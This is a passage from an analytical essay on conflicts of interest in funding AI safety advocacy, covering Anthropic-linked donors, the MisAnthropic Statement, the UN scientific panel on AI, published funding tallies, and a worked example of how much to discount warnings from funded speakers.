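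Both results are compatible with honest scoring, since Anthropic may have better practices than its competitors and still have let them slip. They are also compatible with a mild bias that raises every company's score, or only Anthropic's, by a few tenths of a point. An independent team could check by applying SaferAI's published method to the same companies without seeing SaferAI's scores. The newsletter objects to the arrangement itself. It argues that in medicine, an early investor in a drug company who paid for an evaluation of the company's drug would have to disclose both the investment and the payment, however critical the evaluation was. No regulator requires the same disclosure from investors in AI companies who fund evaluations of them.

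### Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply nearly all of Coefficient Giving's money. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that a spokesperson told The New York Times the couple had moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. They have not disclosed which nonprofit.

Since the transfer, a rise in Anthropic's share price no longer makes the couple richer, which deals with the most familiar worry. They may still have a weaker interest in the price, because a rise would mean more money for causes they care about if the nonprofit kept the shares and spends the proceeds on those causes. Someone who gives away most of a fortune might care more about funding such causes than about personal wealth. The nonprofit is undisclosed, so outsiders can't check whether it has sold the shares,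 who controls them or who will receive the money.

Tallinn has apparently kept a publicly known stake, while Moskovitz and Tuna gave up the profit from theirs but haven't made clear where it is held. They could easily be more transparent by naming the nonprofit and stating whether it may fund groups that evaluate Anthropic or campaign against it.

Coefficient also has a family connection to Anthropic that a transfer of shares would not remove. Coefficient's co-founder and former head, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job there had influenced Coefficient's grants, but objects that nothing exists to prevent such influence. Coefficient may have internal rules for this, but outsiders have little reason to rely on unpublished rules.

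### Which way a stake pushes

A donor with a stake in an AI company may gain or lose money from a campaign's success, depending on the limit the campaign demands. Suppose a donor, Castell, holds $1 billion of shares in a leading AI company. A halt to AI development that cut the company's value by 60% would cost her $600 million. A licensing rule that the company could easily satisfy, but that shut out smaller rivals, might raise its value by 10% and earn her $100 million.

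If Castell spends $20 million on a campaign for the licensing rule, she profits on average only if the campaign raises the chance of the rule by more than 20 percentage points. That would be an unusually large effect for a campaign, so her shares alone give her little reason to try. If her stake were $18 billion, the rule would be worth $1.8 billion to her, and the campaign would pay for itself by raising the chance by just over one point.

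No such calculation works for the halt, because each percentage point that her money adds to the chance of a halt costs her $6 million on average, on top of what she spent. Anyone who attributes her support to her shares would have to argue that she expects the campaign to fail, or that its warnings raise the share price more than the threat of a halt lowers it.

It is reasonable to suspect donors of protecting their investments when they fund demands for licences, and such rules can end in regulatory capture. The suspicion is much weaker when they fund demands to prohibit superintelligence. It hardly applies to a treaty on autonomous weapons, which would do little to help or harm an AI company unless it sells to armies.

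Many real proposals fall between Castell's two cases. Tallinn's moratorium would stop training but let companies keep selling their existing models. They would save the cost of training, newcomers could not overtake them, and the leading company would keep its lead. But investors who value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion are paying largely for the growth they expect from better models. Its shares would probably fall sharply, though by less than if governments also banned existing products, and perhaps by less than the shares of a rival that was behind.

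The technical details of a limit can also favour one company over another. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based partly on how well a raw model predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied that a limit on this measure alone would be a mistake. Companies measure prediction before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches skills such as coding, so the measure misses whatever a model gains there. Kaplan gave the example of OpenAI's o3, which scored worse than its GPT-4.5 (about 0.902 against about 0.876, where lower is better) even though OpenAI had trained o3 heavily with reinforcement learning to reason through hard problems. He argued that a cap on prediction would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

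Another possible limit would cap the computation used in training. One of Anthropic's co-founders said most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. A cap at that level would not have affected most of them, but it would have stopped any competitor that relied on larger training runs.

Kaplan may well be right about the weakness of Pachocki's measure, and other researchers can test his argument without considering his shares. But each company's scientists know which rule their own models would pass. A donor who shares in a company's profits could sincerely support a limit on AI and still prefer the version that costs the company least.

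A stake might also lead a donor to ask for weaker limits on AI. If Tallinn's $18 billion fell by 60%, he would lose $10.8 billion, about 300 times what he gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. He would still be very rich, so the loss would mainly reduce what he could give away. A conscientious donor might conclude that a milder policy would do more good because it would preserve that money. Campos and Schiff similarly worry that ties to AI companies make funders reluctant to oppose the industry.

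These donors' positions are the opposite of what their shareholdings would suggest, though with so few donors this is weak evidence. Tallinn has the larger known personal stake and is more outspoken in favour of stopping AI development. Moskovitz and Tuna gave up the profit from their stake, but Coefficient's money goes overwhelmingly to research.

### Anthropic's staff as donors

Anthropic's stock market listing will probably create many more donors whose wealth comes from the company. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026. The price reached $111.50 when trading opened the next day but had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November. At that point Canelakes set out what the company, its staff and its founders had promised to charity, using estimates from TechCrunch and the Associated Press.

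| Source | Value | Share price used | When the money can move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | $87.64 | No timetable |
| Shares pledged by staff | $23 billion | $95 | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The company's match for those pledges | $53 billion | $95 | No date given |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | $83 | Up to a year after the listing |

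These sums are uncertain. In its filing for the listing, Anthropic describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Staff can put shares into donor-advised funds, which don't have to pay anything out in a given year. The value of everything in the table also depends on the share price. The first three rows together were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share but $144 billion at $87.64.

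The staff money matters most for campaigns, because thousands of people will each decide where their share goes. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the donation programme. The company adds three shares for every share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for every share that newer employees pledge. Much of the money will probably go to global health or animal welfare. But if a tenth of the $76 billion from staff and matching went to AI safety over ten years, that would be $760 million a year, more than the roughly $555 million that the *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates for the main funders in 2025.

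Pollard describes Coefficient as well placed to direct the new donations. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for such work. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the organisation might grow a lot but that he did not expect it to have "an overwhelmingly dominant role." If Anthropic's employees follow Coefficient's advice, their money will add to the budgets of groups it already favours.

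Gifts like these can give the recipient the same conflict of interest as the donor. A charity that expects 20,000 Anthropic shares would receive $1.9 million at $95 a share, but only $760,000 if a halt cut the price by 60%. A group campaigning for the halt could therefore reduce its own budget by succeeding. It could avoid this by selling the shares on the day they arrived, but that would not protect gifts that donors had only promised.

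Anthropic's employees will probably prefer, on average, charities whose work is compatible with the company continuing its own, because people who believe Anthropic should stop are less likely to work there. They will not act as a bloc, and some may give to the company's critics. But their average preference can affect which groups grow even if no one tells them where to give.

The company also pays for advocacy directly. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that promotes AI safeguards. That is more than 60 times PauseAI's total spending from 2023 to mid-2026. Applying Castell's arithmetic to this money doesn't require weighing a donor's personal motives, since a company has an obvious interest in which safeguards become law.

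### The MisAnthropic Statement and the fear of losing grants

A group that depends on a few donors may keep quiet about a company that those donors own or work for. Silence is harder to detect than a slanted report because it leaves nothing to examine. The incentive can be strong, since people who run such groups can see how quickly their income might disappear. Redwood Research, for example, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It survived on savings. The drop may only reflect when a large grant arrived, and there is no sign that a donor was punishing the group.

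On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published a short text called *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself, while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

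Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised the statement. CAIS accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a central advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause from its safety policy in February 2026, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes CAIS as having "joined" the coalition, which understates its role, since the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to CAIS.

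The roughly 90 names on the website include people who rarely agree about AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some signatories have conflicts of interest of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and now runs another AI company. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes AI models that anyone can download. Business rivals might gain if investors lost confidence in Anthropic just before its listing. These conflicts do not make the charges false, but the standard applied to Tallinn should also apply to these signatories.

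Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, claimed that some groups agreed with the statement but feared for their funding. The claim is plausible but very hard to check, since a group afraid to sign would probably also be afraid to explain why. The list of signatories can at least show whether groups funded by Anthropic's early investors felt able to criticise the company.

| Signatory | Organisation | Known link to the investors |
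| --- | --- | --- |
| Geoffrey Irving | Resolution | $160 million from Coefficient Giving |
| Dan Hendrycks | CAIS | $1.15 million recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024, and $1.62 million for its lobbying arm |
| Nate Soares | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $54,000 recommended by the same fund in 2024; earlier grants from Open Philanthropy |
| Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie | French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) | The Survival and Flourishing Fund among its funders in 2024 |
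| Holly Elmore | PauseAI US | Small early grants from the same fund, then a refusal in its main 2024 round |
| Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre | FLI | Tallinn is one of five directors |

Irving is the most striking signatory, given the size of Resolution's grant. CAIS also took a risk, because nearly half of its operating revenue in 2022 and 2023 came from Open Philanthropy, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The leaders of ControlAI, PauseAI's global body and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI signed too. Whatever pressure exists did not stop the best-known groups that campaign for limits from speaking out.

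The list doesn't disprove Hendrycks's claim either. Resolution already had its grant, so it had less to lose than a small group waiting for a decision. PauseAI US had little to fear from a fund that had already turned it down. The groups that campaign for a halt had little reason to expect much money from Anthropic's staff.

Nobody signed as a member of Redwood Research or Epoch AI, both of which have large grants from Coefficient. Staff there may have disagreed with the statement. Redwood's researchers could think that Anthropic is safer than its competitors, or that insulting a company makes it less willing to cooperate with outside researchers. Epoch publishes data and might avoid taking sides on principle. The list of signatories doesn't show whether people stayed off it because they disagreed, wanted to protect their access to AI companies or feared losing a grant.

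Such fear can deter groups from signing even if it is unfounded. Nothing on record suggests that Tallinn, Moskovitz or Tuna would punish a group for signing, and Tallinn has been asking governments to stop the kind of AI training that the statement condemns. But an applicant who has never met them might not want to risk it. The staff's pledges gave charities another reason for caution that same week, since one hoping for gifts from Anthropic's employees would not want to call their employer reckless.

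Funders could reduce this fear by publicly promising that criticism of any company will not count against an applicant. The promise would be more convincing if they renewed the grants of groups that had signed. By the end of 2027, it should be possible to compare how funding changed for the signatories and for similar groups that did not sign. The comparison would be rough, because funders may drop a group for many reasons.

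### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations has its own dispute about AI money. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is supposed to give governments a shared account of the evidence. Campaigns for a treaty would benefit if the panel found the dangers serious, so its independence matters to them and to their opponents. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026. On 3 March, according to the United Nations, they elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Both had promoted the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

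The co-chairs' promotion of the Global Call shows that they had already reached a view on a question close to the panel's subject, but it does not give either of them a financial stake. Bengio had studied AI for decades by then, and a rule against scientists with opinions would exclude many of the people who know most. The risk is more that the co-chairs' training and existing views could bias their judgment. A panel can guard against this by having members who disagree with them draft or review the passages on issues they have campaigned on.

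Other members have more direct interests. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. They serve in a personal capacity and receive no pay from the UN, but their employers sell the technology that the panel assesses. Their likely bias is towards judging the dangers to be smaller or favouring rules their employers could accept. A critic of the Global Call would fear the opposite bias from the co-chairs. Opposing biases may partly cancel out in a committee, though they can also produce vague compromises.

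The preliminary report of the UN Scientific Panel on AI, which appeared by early July 2026, named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund based on technology wealth. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that naming donors does not manage their influence. The report omitted the amounts, so readers can't tell whether Omidyar paid 1% of the costs or most of them. It also omitted any conditions, the split between money and help in kind, and declarations of the members' interests. Tucker and colleagues add that none of this is evidence of capture.

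Besides disclosure, they want a permanent committee on conflicts of interest, rules on when a member must step aside, and a balance of views in each group of authors. They would also pool donations so that no government's money is tied to a particular piece of work. The European AI & Society Fund protects its grantees in a similar way. They also want a firm separation between the scientists and the UN office that supports them, because that office has its own policy aims.

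Other scientific bodies already have ways to handle members' interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a standing committee that reviews confidential declarations. Experts may disclose more in a confidential form, but the public has to trust the committee. Tucker and colleagues prefer full publication for the AI panel, partly because the panel warned in its own report about concentrated power in the industry.

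Governments left much of this unsettled when they created the UN's AI panel. They could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. At the IPCC, by contrast, a meeting of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest. Citizen Portal reported that a UN official had told reporters the AI panel would have safeguards, as a resolution required.

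In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), published by the British news outlet Byline Times, made the stronger accusation that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Ahmed reported that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response.

That acknowledgement is an admission that some members have interests that could affect their judgment, but not that the panel's findings are biased or were bought. A tie to a donor who once invested in an AI company is also weaker than a salary from an AI company, which several members openly receive. How much Ahmed's charge should count against the panel depends on which members had ties, how much money was involved and whether those members stepped aside from the relevant work. Published declarations would have disclosed the ties and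 the amounts without a journalist having to ask.

The critics have interests of their own in this dispute. Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the Umeå University laboratory where she and her co-authors work receives European Union grants. Tech Policy Press, which published their criticism, has received money from the Omidyar Network. All of this appears in a note below the article.

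## The argument that funding explains the message

Critics of limit campaigns often allege more than a conflict of interest. They argue that money explains why the public hears about AI catastrophe at all, and that people can therefore ignore the warnings. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. A few donors pay for most of the work on AI risk.
2. These donors share an ideology or a financial interest.
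3. Their money determines what the groups they fund say.
4. So the warnings deserve little weight.

Few critics set out the argument this way, and most rely on one or two of the steps. It is easy to show that a few donors dominate the field, but the conclusion depends much more on how their money affects the message, which is harder to find out.

### Critics on the right and the left

David Sacks made the best-known version of the argument in November 2025. In a post on X, he claimed that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had paid for a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). His evidence was a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

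Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes more about ideology than profit. In *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, published in Techdirt, she argues that effective altruism attracted recruits with charity for the global poor and then steered them towards AI risk, which its leaders had cared about most from the start. She quotes their old forum posts at length. In 2013, for example, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the rest of the movement mattered to him only because it would eventually bring more people into "the actual plot".

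The posts show that some leaders wanted to keep AI risk in the background when talking to newcomers because they expected the subject to embarrass the movement. That makes it unlikely that they took it up for advantage. The poverty work has also been too expensive to be only a lure. GiveWell, which directs donations to cost-effective health charities, committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and over $400 million in the first half of 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

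By September 2026 President Trump was using similar language. When the heads of the major AI companies asked for slower development and a federal law, he responded by denouncing a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). His administration blamed effective altruism for spreading AI "doom". Critics called this a distraction from growing public concern (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

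Critics on the left often complain about who counts as an expert. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) imagines a United States that regulated drones by ignoring its aviation engineers and paying recent graduates and bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people. In *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, finds the same few intellectual circles, including effective altruists, both in the companies building AI and in the groups warning about it.

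Greenwood's complaint would hold even if every donor were sincere and none profited, so it is harder to dismiss than a charge of greed. It is also partly right. When Coefficient Giving invited people to found new safety projects in 2026, it singled out staff at the leading AI companies as promising candidates. They know the technology best, but they also come from the circles Marshall describes. An aviation inspector would know little about testing a system that might deceive its testers, but could teach the field a lot about reporting accidents and certifying products.

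Others on the left suspect a commercial motive. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, accuses AI firms of using unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on their smaller rivals.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle called this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists". The name refers to laws in some American states that made liquor shops close on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to shut for a day. Politicians could please both groups while citing only the Baptists' reasons.

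Nobody in Yandle's story has to lie. The Baptists meant what they said, and they need not have met a bootlegger. The theory helps explain why such laws pass and last, but it can't show whether drinking on Sundays does any harm.

Regulatory capture occurs when rules are shaped to serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. In AI, the dispute over it has mostly been about licences. In 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed that companies should need a licence to work on advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objected that only a few companies could cope with such a system, which would entrench them further. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden only companies with vast resources and give smaller ones an advantage.

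Both could be right, depending on how the law works. Suppose a licence costs $10 million per model. A company with $10 billion in revenue would hardly notice, but a start-up with $20 million would lose half its revenue. If the law covers only models that cost more than $100 million to train, the start-up pays nothing, as Levine says. Once it grew large enough to train such a model, the licence would add less than a tenth to the cost. A licence that took two years to get, or that officials could refuse on vague grounds, would hurt the start-up much more. Raji's worry is therefore stronger for slow or discretionary licences than for expensive ones.

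The companies' behaviour is mixed evidence. Sam Altman of OpenAI urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, an early attempt at binding safety rules. This opposition does not fit well with Yandle's pattern, in which businesses support regulation that they would profit from. The companies' joint appeal of September 2026 for a slowdown and a federal law fits it better, although what they would gain depends on the details of the law.

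A ban on superintelligence doesn't fit the pattern well, because it would forbid the leading companies' most valuable future product as well as their competitors'. A company that supported limits for profit would be more interested in exemptions, such as permission to keep selling existing models during a moratorium on training.

### Adding up the money

A funding map is a published tally of the money going to a group of organisations, usually made by a critic. Weiss-Blatt's is the best known for AI risk. When Sacks cited her research in November 2025, she put the total at more than $1 billion across hundreds of groups, and by October 2026 she put it at $2.879 billion. *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the conservative advocacy group the Bull Moose Project, gives a much higher figure and also covers political donations and people connected with Anthropic.

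| | Weiss-Blatt (October 2026) | Bull Moose Project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headline total | $2.879bn | $43bn |
| Coefficient Giving's part | About $2.034bn | $3.9bn |
| Other large items | $486m for the Future of Life Institute's network | $611m in political donations |
| Money not yet given when counted | Part of the $1bn or more projected for Coefficient in 2026 | $37.8bn in pledges |

Weiss-Blatt's figure is a reasonable estimate of Coefficient's AI spending. Open Philanthropy's grants up to 2023 and Coefficient's totals for 2024 to 2026 add up to at least $1.85 billion, excluding some of its policy grants. However, about half of her figure is a projection for a year that had not ended. Coefficient may have committed much of this money by October, but a forecast is weak evidence of what anyone has already paid for.

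The $486 million for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and its affiliates includes transfers that no one has shown were spent. FLI's affiliate Lightcone, for example, apparently still had $174.4 million at the end of 2024. Money that is still invested may pay for a campaign later, but it hasn't paid for one yet.

Neither total shows how much went to campaigns for limits on AI. FLI, which runs the best-funded one, spent $79.9 million from 2023 to 2025, according to its accounts. That includes its research grants and other projects unrelated to AI limits. Even if all of it counted as campaigning, it would be only about 3% of Weiss-Blatt's total, or 4% without the projection for 2026. PauseAI and the French Center for AI Safety would add very little.

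Including ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would raise the share somewhat. But campaigns other than FLI's would need to have spent over $100 million in total to bring it to a tenth, even without the 2026 projection. ControlAI's plan for what it could do with $50 million a year suggests that it has had far less. A critic could fairly count all lobbying and policy work instead. That would give a much larger share, perhaps a third if other donors resembled the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024, but most of this work is not campaigning for a ban.

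The Bull Moose Project's total is much less useful for this purpose. About 87% of it is pledges. Two-thirds of the $5.9 billion that donors have supposedly spent is Coefficient's grants, which come to nearly twice what Weiss-Blatt attributes to Coefficient, even with her projection included. At least $1.8 billion must therefore have gone to causes other than AI, the largest of which are global health and farm animals. Yet the Bull Moose Project said in its press release that the whole sum had supported "Democrats and left-wing causes", a description that fits malaria prevention poorly.

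The report's figures on political donations are more relevant to the claim of a shared ideology. According to the report, 99.8% of the $611 million went to Democrats, including all $135 million from Dustin Moskovitz. Republicans have an understandable reason to be wary of donors with that record, even though the money went to politicians and not to campaigns for limits on AI.

A blog post about the report, *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, compares it to a "red string board" and notes that the Bull Moose Project has financial ties to an institute overseen by Trump's former chief of staff. Those ties are a reason to check the numbers, but they would be just as misleading if the group had no such ties.

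Even after these corrections, a few donors pay for most work on AI risk. Coefficient alone accounts for about 70% of Weiss-Blatt's total. In a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff expect nearly all of the 2026 money to come from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, with some from other donors Coefficient advises. Sacks accused Coefficient of buying a publicity campaign, but most of its AI money pays for research. FLI, which does run such campaigns, is funded mainly by Vitalik Buterin's gift.

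### Salaries in Congress and newsrooms

Donors can also influence a debate by paying people who work inside other institutions. In 2023, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had effectively created the nonprofit the year before. The first group of fellows cost nearly $3 million. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow in their office, as did Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

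Think tanks received much larger sums directly. Open Philanthropy gave $97 million in two grants to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and $15.5 million to RAND in April and May 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. In April 2023, a RAND researcher sent a detailed plan for AI licensing to members of the Omidyar Network, saying he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the plan was unfinished and said its donors could not influence its conclusions.

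Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought fellows should not work on subjects where their funder has policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts through a foundation that seemed independent. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy and did not choose the offices where fellows worked. Paying for fellows in Congress is legal, and he and Levine mentioned other groups that do it.

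Skaggs's comparison is useful because many people would accept the arrangement that served a cause they liked and object to the other. He wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Disclosure would help a senator judge a fellow's advice, but the senator might still have no one else to ask. Both sides told Politico that Congress had too few staff who understood technology.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, was more worried about attention. He feared that Congress would deal with AI once and then move on. If so, each hearing about extinction could take the place of one about bias, privacy or misinformation. A RAND spokesman answered that analysts can study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. That is true of analysts, who can hire more colleagues, but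 Venkatasubramanian's concern was the limited time lawmakers have for hearings.

Three years later, the AI companies were still asking Congress for a federal law, so it is hard to say that the network got what it wanted. Present harms were also still getting attention. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. This is only modest evidence against Venkatasubramanian's argument, since state prosecutors can act without waiting for Congress.

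Some of the same donors also pay journalists. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters with outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME and the Guardian and pays their salaries, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Its funders include Open Philanthropy, FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Editors can still reject a story, but a newsroom that gets a free AI reporter will probably publish more about AI. This money may affect public opinion more than a small protest group could, but a tally of grants to campaign groups would not include it.

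### Buying opinions or finding them

The evidence mostly suggests that donors who want more warnings about AI look for people who already agree, rather than trying to change people's minds. For example, in a document from August 2022, Open Philanthropy described the Horizon fellowship as open to people who shared its interest in global catastrophes. It added that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not require any particular worldview. Politico noted that this wording no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship.

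If donors determined the message, groups that lost a donor's support should have changed what they said. PauseAI US kept demanding a pause after the Survival and Flourishing Fund declined to fund the group in 2024. FLI became more political without Buterin's approval. These are only two cases, and groups that quietly gave up or softened their demands would be harder to notice.

Some evidence suggests that the wider movement changes minds. Weiss-Blatt cites a 2017 survey of effective altruists in which new members typically first cared about poverty and later turned to other causes, including AI. She also quotes a former organiser who felt that a career coach had a hidden agenda of pushing people towards work on AI. Neither the survey nor the organiser's account shows whether members were persuaded by arguments, by friends or by the prospect of a job. Jobs will probably matter more now that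 one funder expects to spend over $1 billion a year.

Money can mislead the public about what experts think even if it changes no expert's mind and they all say what they believe. Suppose that 20 out of 100 experts fear an AI catastrophe, and a donor pays 15 of them to write and speak full-time. Five of the unworried experts give interviews, and the rest stay silent. The public then hears from 20 experts, 75% of whom are worried, although the true share is 20%.

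This argument is stronger than the allegation that campaigners say what they are paid to say. Answering it requires asking experts who don't usually speak publicly. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no ties to companies. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, at 10% or more, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

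Researchers who answer such a survey may be more worried than those who ignore it, and Katja Grace, who led the survey, is openly concerned about AI. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that donors have created the appearance of concern by paying a small, worried minority to speak. It doesn't show that experts want a ban, since someone who puts the risk at 10% might prefer more research to a ban. Much of Coefficient's spending reflects that view.

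### What the public fears

Sacks's comparison of China and the United States can't show that donors caused American distrust, because the two countries also differ in their news media, governments and recent economic growth. A better test would be to compare American opinion before and after the campaigns, or similar countries with different amounts of campaigning, but Sacks did neither.

If the campaigns had created the distrust, people should worry most about the harms the campaigns discuss. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses, which are not what the billionaires talk about. An experiment with 3,467 British adults supports his claim. Researchers measured how willing participants were to act after reading about different harms from AI. Human extinction came last, scoring 14 out of 100, according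 to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The same post compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people, with a petition that gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town.

Weiss-Blatt seems to agree. A summary of her newsletter in Reletter's *AI PANIC* describes years of extinction narratives that "failed to resonate with the public". But Sacks cited her work as evidence for the opposite conclusion, that such narratives had turned Americans against AI.

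Many Americans take the risk of extinction seriously. Hashim and colleagues cite a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63% thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Among both Trump and Harris voters, 17% thought it almost certain. Hashim and colleagues write for Transformer, a newsletter whose publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), as the newsletter disclosed in *What Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would actually do*. Politico published the poll, so readers can check it without trusting the newsletter.

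People may well believe that AI could kill them and still be more willing to act against a nearby data centre. The campaigns might have contributed to the belief, as might the companies' own warnings. In another poll cited by Hashim and colleagues, 60% of voters thought that AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". But the fear is older than the campaigns. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, and in 2016, when FLI's tax returns showed no paid staff, an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg whether the fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he said it was hysterical.

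An Open Philanthropy spokesperson gave Roytburg a similar answer to Sacks's charge, saying that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view that AI poses unprecedented risks, and that much of its work aims to speed up scientific progress. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, defended funding unpopular ideas more generally in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). He said that philanthropy is suited to causes with a strong ethical argument but no majority behind them. This is a good reason to fund neglected research, but a less convincing defence of influencing laws, which are supposed to need majority support. On AI, however, polls suggest that a majority is now worried too.

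### How much to discount a warning

A listener who accepts that a speaker's donors prefer warnings still has to decide how much less to believe the speaker. That should depend on how likely the speaker would be to give the same warning if there were no danger.

Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 50% chance of being real. Nadia, who has no donor to please, warns 80% of the time when a danger is real and 20% when it isn't. Otto, who works for a group whose donors like warnings, warns 95% of the time when a danger is real and 80% when it isn't.

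Out of 200 possible dangers, half of them real, Nadia would warn about 80 real ones and 20 false ones. Her warnings are right in 80 cases out of 100, so a warning from her should raise the listener's belief from 50% to 80%. Otto would warn about 95 real dangers and 80 false ones. He is right in 95 cases out of 175, so his warning should raise the belief only to 54%. In general, if *p* is the listener's starting belief, *a* is how often the speaker warns when the danger is real, and *b* is how often the speaker warns when it isn't, then

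belief after a warning = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

| Speaker | Warns when danger is real | Warns when it isn't | Belief after a warning | Belief if the speaker does not warn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nadia | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Otto | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Someone paid always to warn | 100% | 100% | 50% | Never happens |

Otto's warning should only slightly raise a listener's estimate of the danger, but it should never lower it. Even if a speaker is paid to warn every time, the listener's estimate stays at 50%. Critics who treat the funding of a warning as evidence that AI is safe therefore go too far. Their inference would hold only if the speaker were more likely to warn about a false danger than a real one.

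The listener would, however, learn a lot from Otto's silence. He fails to warn about only 5 real dangers but 20 false ones, so if he said nothing, the listener's belief that the danger is real should fall to 20%, as it would if Nadia said nothing. By the same reasoning, people should pay attention when a group known for its warnings announces that a feared ability has not appeared in a new model.

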